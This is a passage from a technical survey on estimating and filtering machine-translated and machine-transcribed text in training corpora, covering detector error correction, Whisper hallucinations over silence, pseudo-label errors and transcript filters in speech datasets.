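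This method suits Yiddish because the language has few native sites and the spam is easy to tell from them. Nobody could list every native Spanish site, though counting language editions would still work. The farmers' association has thirteen versions, about half as many as the average suspected site in the Yiddish sample, so an audit would flag it only if the threshold were low. That threshold would also flag many government portals and international charities that pay for human translation.

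The method can't detect a machine translation pasted into an ordinary Yiddish forum, or one on a site whose addresses contain no language code. Its main advantage is that it finds a flawless translation on a site with 25 language editions as easily as a terrible one.

### Classifiers and human readers

Other estimates come from the text itself. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes HPLT v2, a corpus built from Common Crawl and Internet Archive crawls. A classifier labelled the documents by text type, such as narrative, opinion or "machine translated". In English, 3.3% of documents were labelled only "machine translated".

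The 3.3% figure covers only the pages left after the pipeline had removed those whose HTML contained tags typical of machine translation. Another 23.6% of documents received several labels, which may include "machine translated". The classifier's average F1 score was 77% in the five languages of its training data and 66% in eleven others. Those scores cover all text types together, so its accuracy on machine translation alone could be much better or worse.

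Human readers have also checked samples, but for unnatural text in general, not just machine output. In HPLT v2, they marked about 10% of documents as unnatural on average, and up to 30% in some languages. Documents from Common Crawl's 2017–2020 snapshots were about half as likely to look unnatural as those from older snapshots or from the Internet Archive, probably because Common Crawl changed how it chose sites in 2017 and avoided more spam. The share of unnatural text in a corpus can therefore fall even while it is rising on the web.

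HPLT 3.0 includes crawls up to 2025, so its samples are the most recent of these. Oepen and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the share of unnatural documents in each of 23 languages. The interval is 0% to 1% for Catalan, 5% to 10% for Spanish, 13% to 23% for Japanese and 24% to 30% for Czech.

The narrow Czech interval accounts only for sampling error, not for disagreement between readers, which was very wide for Czech. These figures are neither upper nor lower bounds on the amount of machine translation, because keyword lists inflate them and readers miss some fluent translations.

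### Correcting a detector's count

Every detector misses some machine translations and flags some human text. An auditor who knows both error rates can correct for them.

Let *r* be MT recall, the share of machine translations that the detector flags, and let *f* be the false-positive rate, the share of human text that it flags by mistake. The false-positive rate is 1 minus human recall. If the true share of machine translation is *p*, then the share of the corpus that the detector flags, *q*, is:

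*q* = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026), in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, tested a detector based on XLM-R, a multilingual language model, on passages of medical text. It caught 93% of the translations by systems absent from its training data, and wrongly flagged about 24% of the human translations. If a detector with those error rates flagged 40% of an English corpus, the true machine-translated share would be (0.40 − 0.24) / (0.93 − 0.24), or 23%.

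Of every 1,000 documents, 232 are machine translations, and the detector flags 216 of them. It also flags 184 of the 768 human documents, so 46% of its 400 flags are wrong. Using the raw count of flags as an estimate would overstate the number of machine translations by almost three-quarters.

The formula works only if recall is clearly higher than the false-positive rate. Yemanberhan and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4, a general language model, English translations of EU legislation and asked whether a person or a machine had translated each one. It flagged 23% of the machine translations and 26% of the human ones. If it flagged 40% of a corpus, the formula would put the machine-translated share at (0.40 − 0.26) / (0.23 − 0.26), or −467%.

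A less absurd result would be more dangerous because people might believe it. If the same model flagged 25% of a corpus, the formula would give an estimate of 33%. If it flagged 24%, the estimate would double to 67%. The estimate is this sensitive because the formula divides by the difference between the two rates, which is only three points and may be due to chance. When the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero. Such a detector flags the same share of any corpus, so its count contains no information about machine translation.

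Even a good detector's error rates should be measured on text similar to the corpus. Yemanberhan and colleagues tested the XLM-R detector on three kinds of English text. The last column shows the actual share that a flagged share of 40% would imply under each set of error rates.

| Text used to measure the error rates | Recall on unfamiliar systems | False-positive rate | True share if 40% is flagged |
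|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational text | 0.92 | 0.36 | 7% |
| Medical text | 0.93 | 0.24 | 23% |
| EU legislation | 0.54 | 0.26 | 50% |

A web corpus contains all of these kinds of text and many others, so an auditor who borrows error rates from a published test could be off severalfold. The auditor can check the borrowed rates against the share of the corpus that the detector flags. If the rates fit, that share has to lie between the false-positive rate, which is what a corpus with no machine translation would produce, and the recall, which is what a corpus of only machine translation would produce. If the medical detector flagged only 15% of a corpus, the formula would give a negative share of machine translation, and the auditor would know that the borrowed rates didn't fit.

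Yemanberhan and colleagues measured false positives on human translations, but most documents in an English corpus are not translations, so a detector may well flag them less often. If it wrongly flagged only 10% of the human text in the corpus, the same 40% would mean a true share of 36% instead of 23%.

False positives matter most when machine translation is rare. For example, a classifier labelled 3.3% of English documents in HPLT v2 as machine-translated, but the true share depends on its error rates, which are hypothetical here. If the classifier catches 70% of machine translations and mislabels 2% of other documents, the true share is 1.9%. If it catches only half but never mislabels other documents, the true share is 6.6%. If it catches 70% and mislabels 3.3% of other documents, the true share is zero.

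The safest course is to measure both rates on a random sample of documents from the corpus being audited, after establishing each document's origin from evidence other than its wording, such as archived HTML or a publisher's records.

### Caption hours

YouTube labels captions as automatic or manual, so the machine-transcribed share of speech collected from it can be counted directly. YODAS, the collection of YouTube speech that Li, Takamichi and colleagues built, contains 335,845 hours with automatic captions and 86,400 hours with manual ones, so automatic captions cover 80% of the captioned hours. Another 144,174 hours have no captions in the dataset.

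The paper gives a total of 480,000 hours for the manual and automatic parts, but they add up to 422,245. The automatic hours and the hours without captions add up to 480,019, so the stated total probably comes from adding the wrong pair. Dividing the automatic hours by 480,000 would give an incorrect share of 70%. All three parts total 566,419 hours, which agrees with the paper's overall figure of more than 560,000 by July 2023.

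The true share of machine transcripts is probably higher than 80%, because uploaders can add a speech recogniser's output as a manual track. Nobody knows how often they do this. If a quarter of the manual hours were machine transcripts, the share would be 85%.

The share also doesn't represent YouTube as a whole. Li, Takamichi and colleagues looked for videos with a Creative Commons licence, set their searches to favour videos with captions, and prioritised search terms from less prominent languages. They then collected other videos from the same channels. A dataset of cooking videos or news broadcasts could have a very different mix.

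The overall automatic share also doesn't apply to each language. The manual part covers 140 languages, but the automatic part covers only 14 or 20 (the paper gives both figures), because YouTube's recogniser supported few languages at the time. The automatic share is therefore zero for most languages in the dataset, and it must average more than 80% across the languages YouTube could transcribe. As YouTube adds languages, fewer will have a share of zero.

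Hours are also a poor guide to the amount of text. Many of the automatic captions cover long stretches of music or background noise, and developers who filter for a good match between text and audio will discard much of this material. The share of machine-worded text in the filtered data could therefore be well below 80%.

### Languages and media without an estimate

Most languages have no estimate. Penedo and colleagues found text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, while Thompson and colleagues covered 90 languages and could compare their count with the total amount of text for only 54 of them. The Yiddish audit gives one of the few figures specific to a small language.

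The missing languages have different problems. In 1,320 of Penedo and colleagues' 1,868 combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Most Bible translations are human work. The Wikipedia text may include a lot of machine translation, as volunteers' estimates for some African-language editions suggest, but only if a translation system supports the language. Thompson and colleagues don't expect their findings to extend to languages that no system supports. The highest shares of machine translation are therefore likely to be in small languages that are supported, because software can easily produce more text in them than their speakers do. More languages will join this group as translation systems add them.

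There seems to be no estimate, in any language, even English, of how much web text consists of machine transcripts, such as those of podcasts, recorded lectures, council meetings and webinars. The HPLT v2 classifier labelled 0.2% of English documents as "spoken", a text type that would include many transcripts. But it doesn't separate human transcripts from automatic ones, and it may give a polished transcript another label because it reads like an article. The YODAS figures don't provide an estimate either, since they describe captions on a video platform and not the transcripts that people copy to other sites. There is also no figure for translations of machine transcripts, like the twelve foreign-language versions of the adviser's talk. A count of translations would include them without showing that speech recognition came first.

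A corpus builder can estimate how much of a corpus is machine-translated or machine-transcribed by sampling. If an auditor draws 400 documents at random and establishes where each came from, the estimate will be accurate to within about five percentage points, whether the corpus has a hundred thousand documents or ten billion. Establishing the origin of each document is the difficult part. In the Icelandic part of a corpus, web addresses and archived pages will show where many documents came from. For a transcript on a podcast's website, often only the podcaster knows whether a person or a machine produced it, and the auditor may have to ask.

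## Machine transcripts in speech data: what they do and how to filter them

Developers train speech recognition systems on recordings paired with transcripts. They collect many of these pairs from the web, where older speech recognition systems produced a lot of the transcripts. A new system trained on such pairs learns to reproduce the older systems' output, including the mistakes. But because developers have the audio, they can check a transcript against it.

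### Transcript-ese

Radford and colleagues use the word "transcript-ese" for the habits a model picks up from machine transcripts. When they collected training data for Whisper, they found that existing ASR systems often left out features of written language that are hard to infer from sound, such as question marks, exclamation marks, paragraph breaks and capitals. Some systems applied simple formatting rules but never produced a comma.

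Missing or wrong words are a more serious problem than missing commas, which are easy to restore afterwards. YODAS, in which automatic captions cover most of the captioned hours, allows a direct test of their effect. Li, Takamichi and colleagues trained one English model on 100,000 utterances with manual captions and another on 100,000 with automatic captions, after removing utterances whose text fitted the audio poorly. They counted errors in characters instead of words.

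| Captions used for training | Characters added | Characters left out | Characters substituted | Total error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 3.2% | 7.5% | 4.2% | 14.9% |
| Automatic | 1.6% | 26.6% | 4.1% | 32.3% |

The model left out over a quarter of what people said, and its error rate more than doubled. Wrong words in the automatic captions probably weren't the cause, because a model that had learned them should substitute more characters, and this one didn't.

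The way YouTube splits automatic captions into short chunks may explain part of this. If a chunk's timestamps are slightly off, its clip includes speech that is transcribed in the next chunk, and the model learns to skip speech. Automatic utterances are also shorter, averaging 3.2 seconds against 5.6. If those averages held after filtering, the second model trained on about 90 hours of audio and the first on about 155. The experiment is good evidence against training on raw automatic captions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a recogniser's mistakes.

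A larger comparison found a much smaller gap. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open reproduction of Whisper and its training dataset, also reports on models trained on 190,000 hours of English from YODAS, with manual and automatic captions mixed. Those models did worse than models trained on the filtered OLMoASR dataset at every size compared, but by at most 2.7 percentage points. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this gap isn't purely an effect of machine captions.

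### Errors that pseudo-labels pass on

Pseudo-labels allow a cleaner test, because the developer knows which system produced them. An existing model, called the teacher, transcribes audio, and a student model trains on the transcripts. Unlabelled machine transcripts should affect a student in the same way, even though the developer doesn't know that a model produced them.

*Pseudo2Real* (Lin, Li Liang and colleagues, 2025) studied English speech with ten African accents. One speaker in the training data said that "none of the equipment has survived", but the teacher model's transcript ended "the equipment as a vif". After training on such transcripts, the student model transcribed "If the child survives", from a different recording, as "if the child is a vice". It had transcribed "survives" correctly before this training.

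A teacher model tends to make the same mistake whenever an accent produces the same sounds, and the student model learns that mistake as if it were a rule. If the mistakes were random, the student could largely ignore them because they would be inconsistent. The student also makes mistakes on rare words, and in the same test sentence it turned "colonic polyps" into "colonic politics".

Even so, the pseudo-labels improved the models overall. The table gives the average WER for two sizes of Whisper, each trained on its own transcripts of the new accents. A WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

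| Training on the new accents | Whisper tiny | Whisper small |
|---|---|---|
| None | 106.5% | 54.9% |
| All pseudo-labels | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| Only pseudo-labels with high confidence scores | 88.7% | 48.8% |
| Human transcripts | 62.6% | 41.0% |

Discarding low-confidence transcripts barely helped the smaller model and slightly harmed the larger one. Confidence scores don't reliably identify systematic errors, since a model can give a high score to a mistake it always makes.

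Lin and colleagues had more success with a correction to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took other accents for which they had human transcripts and trained one copy of the model on those and a second copy on pseudo-labels for the same audio. The difference between the two copies represents what the pseudo-labels did wrong, and they added a fraction of it to the student:

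corrected weights = student's weights + λ × (weights from human transcripts − weights from pseudo-labels)

A λ of 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. The correction reduced the average WER to 57.7% for Whisper tiny and 45.0% for Whisper small, but it raised the small model's WER on Hausa-accented English from 58.2% to 78.0%. The correction requires a known teacher and human transcripts of comparable speech, so developers can't use it on downloaded transcripts of unknown origin.

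When developers already have human transcripts of the right kind of speech, adding pseudo-labels can make a model worse. In *ReHear*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started from Whisper large-v3 and four English datasets, each with some human-transcribed audio and a larger amount that they treated as untranscribed. On recordings of meetings, a model trained on 16 hours of human transcripts had a WER of 9.66%. Adding pseudo-labels for another 61 hours raised it to 16.52%. Strict filtering by confidence, speaking rate and repetitiveness brought it down to 11.00%, which was still worse than using no pseudo-labels. The other three datasets showed the same pattern with smaller differences.

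The two studies are compatible because machine transcripts help a model when there is nothing better to train it on and harm it when there is. The developer of an English recogniser can therefore filter out suspected machine transcripts strictly, while someone working on a language with 20 hours of human transcripts may be better off keeping some.

### Stock phrases over silence

If the agricultural adviser stops talking for half a minute and the microphone picks up only wind and bleating, the correct transcript is empty, but Whisper may well produce "Thanks for watching."

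Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, measured how often this happens. They collected 301,317 clips of silence, noise, animals, machinery and other sounds, leaving out everything tagged as speech, singing or music. Whisper large-v3 produced words for 40.3% of the clips, an error researchers call hallucination.

A few phrases made up much of the hallucinated text. "Thank you" accounted for 24.8% of the hallucinations and "thanks for watching" for another 10.3%. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" accounted for 0.46%, or more than 500 clips, and "Hello everyone welcome to my channel" for 0.02%.

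The overall rate depends heavily on the test. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper produced words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, tested the same model on 800 clips of environmental sound and got text for 44%, even with Whisper's built-in check for silence switched on. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that Whisper produced words for 62% of 42 clips of background noise and some output, even if only a full stop, for all of them.

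Barański and colleagues attribute the common phrases to Whisper's training on video transcriptions. Whisper's decoder produces likely text even when the audio contains little information. "Thanks for watching" often appears next to music or silence at the end of a video.

The phrases don't show that Whisper learned from machine-made captions. Presenters do say "thanks for watching", so both human captioners and speech recognisers would transcribe it. The subtitle credit, if anything, suggests human work, because Amara is a platform where volunteers write subtitles. Nobody speaks the credit aloud, so a recogniser would be unlikely to output it before being trained on captions that contained it.

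The phrases become evidence of machine transcription only after someone publishes Whisper's output. No one typing up the adviser's talk would put "Thanks for watching" between two sentences about worming. An Amara credit on the transcript of a podcast that was never on Amara is even stronger evidence.

Some invented text is more harmful than a polite phrase. Koenecke and colleagues, whose study Zolkepli cites, used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 recordings of people with and without aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of those were harmful, for example because they described violence. Transcripts of speakers with longer pauses, a symptom of aphasia, contained more invented text.

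Whisper is also a popular teacher model, so students trained on its transcripts may acquire the fault. Developers usually delete hallucinated pseudo-labels before training. Zolkepli argues that this hides the problem without fixing it, because the student never sees a clip whose correct transcript is empty. Speech datasets rarely contain such clips, since their builders cut recordings down to the parts with speech. He found hallucinations in 0.41% of clips from a dataset cut this way, compared with 54.7% in uncut YouTube audio. His argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because none of the five models he tested was a student trained on filtered pseudo-labels from Whisper.

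### Language, letter case and repeated lines

Most filters start by checking that the speech and text are in the same language. One program identifies the language of the audio, another identifies that of the text, and the developer removes pairs that don't match. This catches the Spanish talk with English subtitles that YODAS could have filed as English speech, but not an English machine transcript of an English talk.

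Radford and colleagues made an exception for English text paired with non-English speech, which they kept as training data for speech translation. A language check doesn't distinguish human translations from machine translations, so Whisper may have learned to translate partly from machine output.

Letter case and punctuation are the traditional signs of a machine transcript. Radford and colleagues considered a transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case very unlikely to have been written by a human. The rule is good but imperfect, because live television captioners have often worked in capitals, and many people caption their own videos in lower case.

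In *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset*, Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) applied such a rule to French YouTube subtitles for a text corpus. They had already excluded every track that YouTube marked as automatic. Of the 51,934 videos that passed a language check, 45,488 had subtitles with capitals, lower-case letters and punctuation. So about one in eight of the supposedly manual tracks looked like raw ASR output. Careless typists probably wrote some of those, and some of the tracks that passed were probably machine transcripts with good punctuation.

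Repeated lines are another sign of a machine transcript. A recogniser sometimes produces the same words over and over, which researchers call looping. Captions that scroll up the screen can also contain each line twice, once for each position. Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts in which a line exactly matched the one before it. This rule will also remove accurate transcripts of songs with repetitive choruses, but losing them matters little in a speech dataset.

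Radford and colleagues also removed near-duplicate transcripts, partly to reduce automatically generated text. After training a first version of Whisper, they ranked their data sources by error rate and size, and inspected the worst and largest by hand. They found many partial or badly timed transcripts, and machine captions that their earlier rules had missed.

### Comparison with fresh ASR output

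A developer who has the audio can run a speech recogniser over it and compare the result with the supplied transcript. If the two have little in common, the transcript is probably incomplete, badly timed or about something else.

At Google, Soltau, Liao and Sak (2016, *Neural Speech Recognizer*) started with about 500,000 hours of YouTube video with English captions and kept only the stretches where the uploaded caption matched their recogniser's output, about a quarter of the total. Enlarging the training set from 5,000 to 125,000 hours reduced one model's WER from 20.3% to 16.7%.

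Other developers have used looser tests. Lakomkin, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *KT-Speech-Crawler*, checked three random phrases from each video and discarded the video if its captions were less than 70% similar to the output of Google's recogniser. They inspected 600 of the resulting samples by hand and estimated that 3.5% of the words were wrong. Gouvert and colleagues compared only the first 30 seconds of each video, which reduced their French collection from 45,488 videos to 37,513. Ngo and colleagues compared whole transcripts with the machine version and removed those with a WER above 50%, then did the same for shorter segments with a limit of 70%.

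### Lists of stock phrases

Developers can also search transcripts for phrases that Whisper is known to hallucinate. Zolkepli merged four public lists into a lexicon of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. The largest list is the full tally from Barański and colleagues' experiments. Another comes from NVIDIA, which uses 3,028 phrases in 23 languages to delete hallucinated pseudo-labels from Granary, a multilingual speech dataset.

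Most of the lexicon is useless for searching. Of the 39,476 entries that Zolkepli examined more closely, 35,594 had occurred only once, and many of those were long fragments that no recogniser is likely to produce again. Many of the remaining 3,882 are everyday expressions, so a filter that deleted every "thank you" would damage many accurate transcripts. To avoid this problem, Barański and colleagues kept only phrases that had occurred more than four times in their tests and were improbable according to a language model trained on ordinary English. Their shorter list includes "thanks for watching" but not "thank you" or "so".

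Phrase lists work best with a voice activity detector, software that finds the speech in a recording. On clips where the detector found no speech, 54% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase in Zolkepli's lexicon. On clips with speech from the same collection, about 20% matched, and people may have said some of those phrases. Barański and colleagues tested both tools on recordings of speech padded with noise. Removing loops and listed phrases reduced the WER from 104.8% to 17.1%, cutting out non-speech before transcription reduced it to 8.0%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%.

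The lexicon can also supply training data. Developers can train a model to output nothing for noise by giving it noise paired with empty transcripts, but the model may then drop real speech too. One Malay version of Whisper, trained partly on non-speech audio, produced words for only 17% of Zolkepli's background-noise clips. But when someone actually spoke the stock phrases, it transcribed 41% of them correctly, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3. Zolkepli therefore had synthetic voices read the phrases aloud and trained Whisper on those recordings together with the noise. His best model produced words for 2.4% of the background-noise clips and transcribed 83% of the spoken phrases correctly.

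### What the OLMoASR figures measure

Ngo and colleagues provide the best figures on how much each filter helps. They started with 3 million hours of English audio from the web, and had about 2 million after splitting the recordings into segments and checking the language. They applied each filter in the table separately to those 2 million hours, trained a very small model on each output, and averaged each model's WER over 14 sets of short recordings.

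| Filter | Hours kept | Share kept | Average WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% |
| Remove transcripts mostly in capitals or lower case | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| Remove repeated lines and capitals | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| Remove repeated lines, capitals and lower case | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
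| Remove transcripts that differ too much from ASR output | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

These are large gains from discarding data. Losing the data did little harm because training didn't require all those hours. In a separate test with a slightly larger model, increasing the filtered data from 50,000 hours to a million reduced the WER by only 2.1 points.

Every filter in the table also removes transcripts that don't fit the audio, whether a person or a machine produced them, so the table doesn't isolate the harm done by machine transcripts. A repeated line, for example, shifts text away from the speech it belongs to, which is harmful even if a person typed it. The comparison filter achieves the lowest WER, but it removes text that differs from a machine's output rather than targeting machine text. The case filter targets machine text most directly and has the smallest effect. This suggests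 that badly matched text did more harm than machine wording, but the evidence is weak because the case filter catches only those machine transcripts that have crude formatting.

The figures also leave out the stylistic side of transcript-ese, because the scoring, as is usual for ASR, ignores capitals and punctuation.

For the final dataset, Ngo and colleagues removed transcripts mostly in capitals but kept those in lower case, because removing both discarded almost 200,000 hours and slightly raised the WER. That is reasonable if the goal is the most accurate recogniser, but it keeps many transcripts that may be machine-made, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know which ones people wrote. The finished dataset has about a million hours, and the models trained on it perform about as well as Whisper, with average WERs of 12.8% and 12.4% at the medium size.

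### Copied output passes the comparison

Comparing transcripts with fresh ASR output to remove machine transcripts has a serious weakness, because it can make a faulty machine transcript look better than an accurate human one. Suppose YouTube's recogniser gets 350 of the 5,000 words in the adviser's talk wrong. If a developer runs the same recogniser again, the captions that the association copied will match its output perfectly. The adviser's own, fully correct transcript will differ from it by 350 words, or 7%.

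Both would pass a filter with an upper limit of 50%. But if a developer lowered the limit to 5% to improve quality, the filter would delete the adviser's transcript and keep the captions with "fifty days".

The comparison filters described above have only an upper limit on how much a transcript can differ from the recogniser's output. Adding a lower limit would also remove transcripts that match the output too closely. In the following invented example, a developer has 1,000 transcripts and tries an upper limit of 50%, first alone and then with a lower limit of 2%.

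| Origin of the transcript | Before filtering | Upper limit only | Both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful human transcript | 400 | 390 | 340 |
| Output of the recogniser used for the comparison | 300 | 300 | 10 |
| Output of a different recogniser | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Human text that doesn't match the audio | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 450 |
| Share that is machine output | 40% | 50% | 22% |

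The upper limit removes nearly all the mismatched text, as intended, but this raises the share of machine transcripts from 40% to 50%. Adding the lower limit reduces that share to 22%, but also removes 50 careful human transcripts, or 13% of those that had passed the upper limit.

The human transcripts that a lower limit removes are mostly those of clear recordings, where a good recogniser makes few mistakes and its output closely matches an accurate human transcript. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, Whisper large-v3 differed from the human reference by only 2.0% on a set of clearly read audiobooks, so a lower limit of 2% would discard a large share of those transcripts. On meetings recorded with a distant microphone, the difference was 34.2%, and the same limit would discard almost none. As recognisers improve, a given limit will discard more human transcripts.

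The upper limit also removes good transcripts. On the African-accented English that Lin and colleagues used, Whisper small had an average WER of 54.9% before any extra training. A flawless human transcript of that speech would therefore differ from Whisper's output by 54.9% on average, which is over the 50% limit. A developer who used that model for the comparison would discard many transcripts that could help train a new model on those accents. Setting separate limits for each source or accent would reduce the loss of good transcripts at both the upper and lower limits.

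A lower limit also has trouble with transcripts that people have partly corrected. If a volunteer fixes 60 of the 350 mistakes in the captions, the result differs from fresh output by 1.2%, and the filter removes it. If the volunteer fixes all 350, the result differs by 7% and the filter keeps it, which is sensible because a fully corrected transcript is as good as one typed from scratch.

Output from a recogniser other than the one used for comparison is harder to catch. Two systems that each get 7% of the words wrong, but mostly different words, can differ from each other by more than 10%, which is about as much as a careful human transcript would differ from either. A developer can compare each transcript with the output of several common recognisers and use the closest match. Each added recogniser catches more machine transcripts but also makes it more likely that an accurate human transcript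 will be flagged by mistake. Outsiders can no longer run the version of YouTube's recogniser that produced its 2019 captions, so they can't include it in the comparison.

Keeping punctuation might make the test more accurate. Developers usually strip it before comparing transcripts so that they compare only the words. But two people who type the same 5,000 words will rarely put every comma in the same place, whereas a copy of a recogniser's output normally keeps its commas. Rejecting transcripts with too few differences should therefore remove fewer human ones if punctuation is counted. This would work only if the recogniser punctuates and nobody has reformatted the text.

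### Recent transcripts and missing audio

The case and punctuation rules are becoming less useful because recognisers now produce both. Whisper contributed to this. Radford and colleagues removed transcripts without normal capitals and commas, then trained Whisper to reproduce the remaining text with its formatting, so its output passes their own filter. Pseudo-label pipelines such as Granary's also include a step that restores punctuation.

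The rules still work on older captions and on raw automatic tracks from YouTube. Gouvert and colleagues collected their subtitles at the end of 2022, a few months after OpenAI released Whisper, so most of the machine transcripts in their data probably came from older systems. The same rule would probably catch a smaller proportion of the machine transcripts in subtitles collected today.

Builders of text corpora have fewer ways to detect machine transcripts, because theirs usually arrive without audio. They can't check the language of the speech, compare the text with a new machine transcript, or check whether anyone was speaking when a stock phrase appeared. They can still look for loops, subtitle credits in odd places, and "thanks for watching" in the middle of a document. Finding one of these is good evidence of a machine transcript, but finding none means little, because Whisper large-v3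 looped in only 0.9% of clips in Zolkepli's tests on short recordings in 58 languages, and a standard repetition filter will often have already deleted documents with loops.

Words that sound right but make no sense are another clue that a machine wrote the transcript. A speech recogniser can easily produce "colonic politics", an error a typist is unlikely to make. A language model can flag such phrases, but not errors like "fifty days" for "fifteen days", which read normally.

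An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how much the text alone reveals. They had a language model correct pseudo-labels for recordings of company earnings calls, then trained a recogniser on the result. The recogniser's WER was 6.34% when the correcting model had both the transcript and the audio, and 7.74% when it had only the transcript. The second figure is not much better than the 8.02% from uncorrected pseudo-labels, and worse than the 6.76% from using no pseudo-labels. Spotting a machine transcript is easier than correcting one, but both depend on errors that show in the text.

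If a corpus has kept video IDs, its builder can recover some of the audio. With few resources, the builder can download the recordings for a random sample of a few hundred transcripts, run two or three recognisers over them, and listen to the places where a transcript and a recogniser's output have the same odd wording. If the speaker clearly says "fifteen" and both have "fifty", the transcript was very probably copied from machine output.

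## Detecting machine translation in web text

The builder of a Spanish corpus who wants to know whether a person or a machine translated the adviser's talk has its web address, the text and perhaps the archived HTML to work from. Searching the address takes almost no computing, and running a classifier over the text takes a few hours of computing per million documents. Some classifiers also use the English original, which somebody must find first. Round-trip detection requires two new translations of every document. None of these methods depends on a watermark, which most web translations lack.

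### Signs on the site

The method that Katz and colleagues used to measure machine translation in Yiddish also works as a filter. Most corpora store web addresses, so a builder can search them for language codes without processing any text. The builder can then count the language editions of each flagged site to avoid removing bilingual newspapers, even unfamiliar ones, because they have one or two editions rather than dozens.

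Archived HTML offers two more signs of machine translation. It may include the name of a translation plug-in, or show that pages in different languages have the same arrangement of headings, images and links. Fetching the HTML takes longer than searching web addresses, so it makes sense to do it only for sites with many language editions.

A site-level filter treats all pages on a site alike. If the farmers' association paid a translator for only its Icelandic version, the filter would remove that page along with the other eleven. Small sites also take a lot of work to sort. The pages that Katz and colleagues couldn't assign to any category made up only 6% of the Yiddish collection but came from about 1,600 domains, a fifth of the total. The builder has to look at the text of pages like these.

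### Classifiers that see only the text

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise translated text since at least 2005. The early ones mostly counted function words, such as "the", "of" and "also", and short sequences of parts of speech. These features reveal little about a text's topic, so a classifier can't just learn which topics are common in translations. In 2015 Volansky and colleagues measured how well individual features separated translated English from original English. Classifiers using average sentence length were right 65% of the time, compared with 81% for punctuation, 96% for function words and 98% for sequences of three parts of speech.

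Other researchers looked for clumsiness specific to machines. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019) describe several such methods in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*. One searched for word patterns with gaps, such as "not only … but also" in human text and "after … after the" in machine text. Others measured how balanced a sentence's grammatical structure was, or how well the sentences of a paragraph fitted together. On single sentences translated by Google, the best earlier method they tested was right only 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

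Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, show that function words still distinguish translations from original text in long passages. They trained classifiers on original and human-translated European Parliament speeches, in passages of about 2,000 tokens. The English classifier labelled 99.4% of its test passages correctly. Its training data contained no machine translation, yet it flagged 90% of the passages translated by Google and about 93% of those translated by two language models.

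A classifier trained on human translations doesn't learn the quirks of one translation system. But it flags both human and machine translations, so it can't distinguish between them.

The strongest single clue in German was *auch* ("also"), which is more common in original text than in translations. Suppose it makes up 1% of the words in original German and 0.7% in translations. A 26-word sentence will usually contain no *auch* either way, but a 2,000-word passage will contain about 20 if it is original and about 14 if it is translated. One such difference is weak evidence, but hundreds together can show whether a passage was translated. But when Valentini and colleagues labelled sentences themselves, they mostly cited odd words or word combinations, not the frequency of common words.

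Longer texts also make it easier to identify the language a machine translation came from. *On the Influence of Machine Translation on Language Origin Obfuscation* (2021) reports that classifiers identified the source language correctly over 99% of the time when given more than 1,000 words.

Rabinovich and Wintner (2016), in *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, confirmed a long-standing problem with text-only classifiers, which lose accuracy when the test texts come from a different domain than the training texts. They proposed sorting new texts into two clusters by their features and then determining which cluster contains the translations. This needs no labelled examples, but in a mixed collection the clusters tend to follow topic unless the method corrects for it.

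How researchers select speeches can affect a classifier's accuracy. Valentini and colleagues repeated their test on a cleaner version of the parliamentary data, limited to confirmed native speakers. The English classifier's accuracy fell to 94.2%, although it had as many training passages as before. The German classifier, which had fewer, detected 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's, down from 100% for both.

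Most recent detectors are neural. A developer takes a language model already trained on a lot of text and fine-tunes it on labelled examples, from which it learns the features that distinguish machine translation. The classifier in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, which labelled 3.3% of English documents as machine-translated, is of this type. Labelling the whole corpus of roughly 10.5 billion documents took 36,700 GPU hours, or about 3.5 GPU hours per million documents.

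The dataset's developers suggest that users could filter on this label, and they publish the classifier's certainty so that users can choose their own threshold. Filtering English pages this way would be risky because the hand-labelled English pages in the classifier's training data contained no machine translations, so the classifier had to learn the label from other languages.

### Classifiers that also read the source

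A source-aware classifier receives both a translation and its original, so it can learn how closely human and machine translators follow the source. For example, the phrase *al final del día* is only slightly odd in Spanish, but next to "at the end of the day" in the English version, it looks like a word-for-word translation. According to the literature review by Yemanberhan and colleagues, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2020) found that neural classifiers did especially well with access to the source. Chichirau and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to several source languages and reported that it remained effective across languages and translation systems.

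The difficulty is finding the source. On the farmers' site, links between the language versions lead to it. If somebody has copied the Spanish text to another site, the builder has to search the other languages for sentences with the same meaning. This search can find the source only if the crawler collected it, and the builder must still decide which of the matching pages came first. The search also shows how many languages a sentence appears in, which Thompson and colleagues used as a separate sign of machine translation.

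### Round-trip translation

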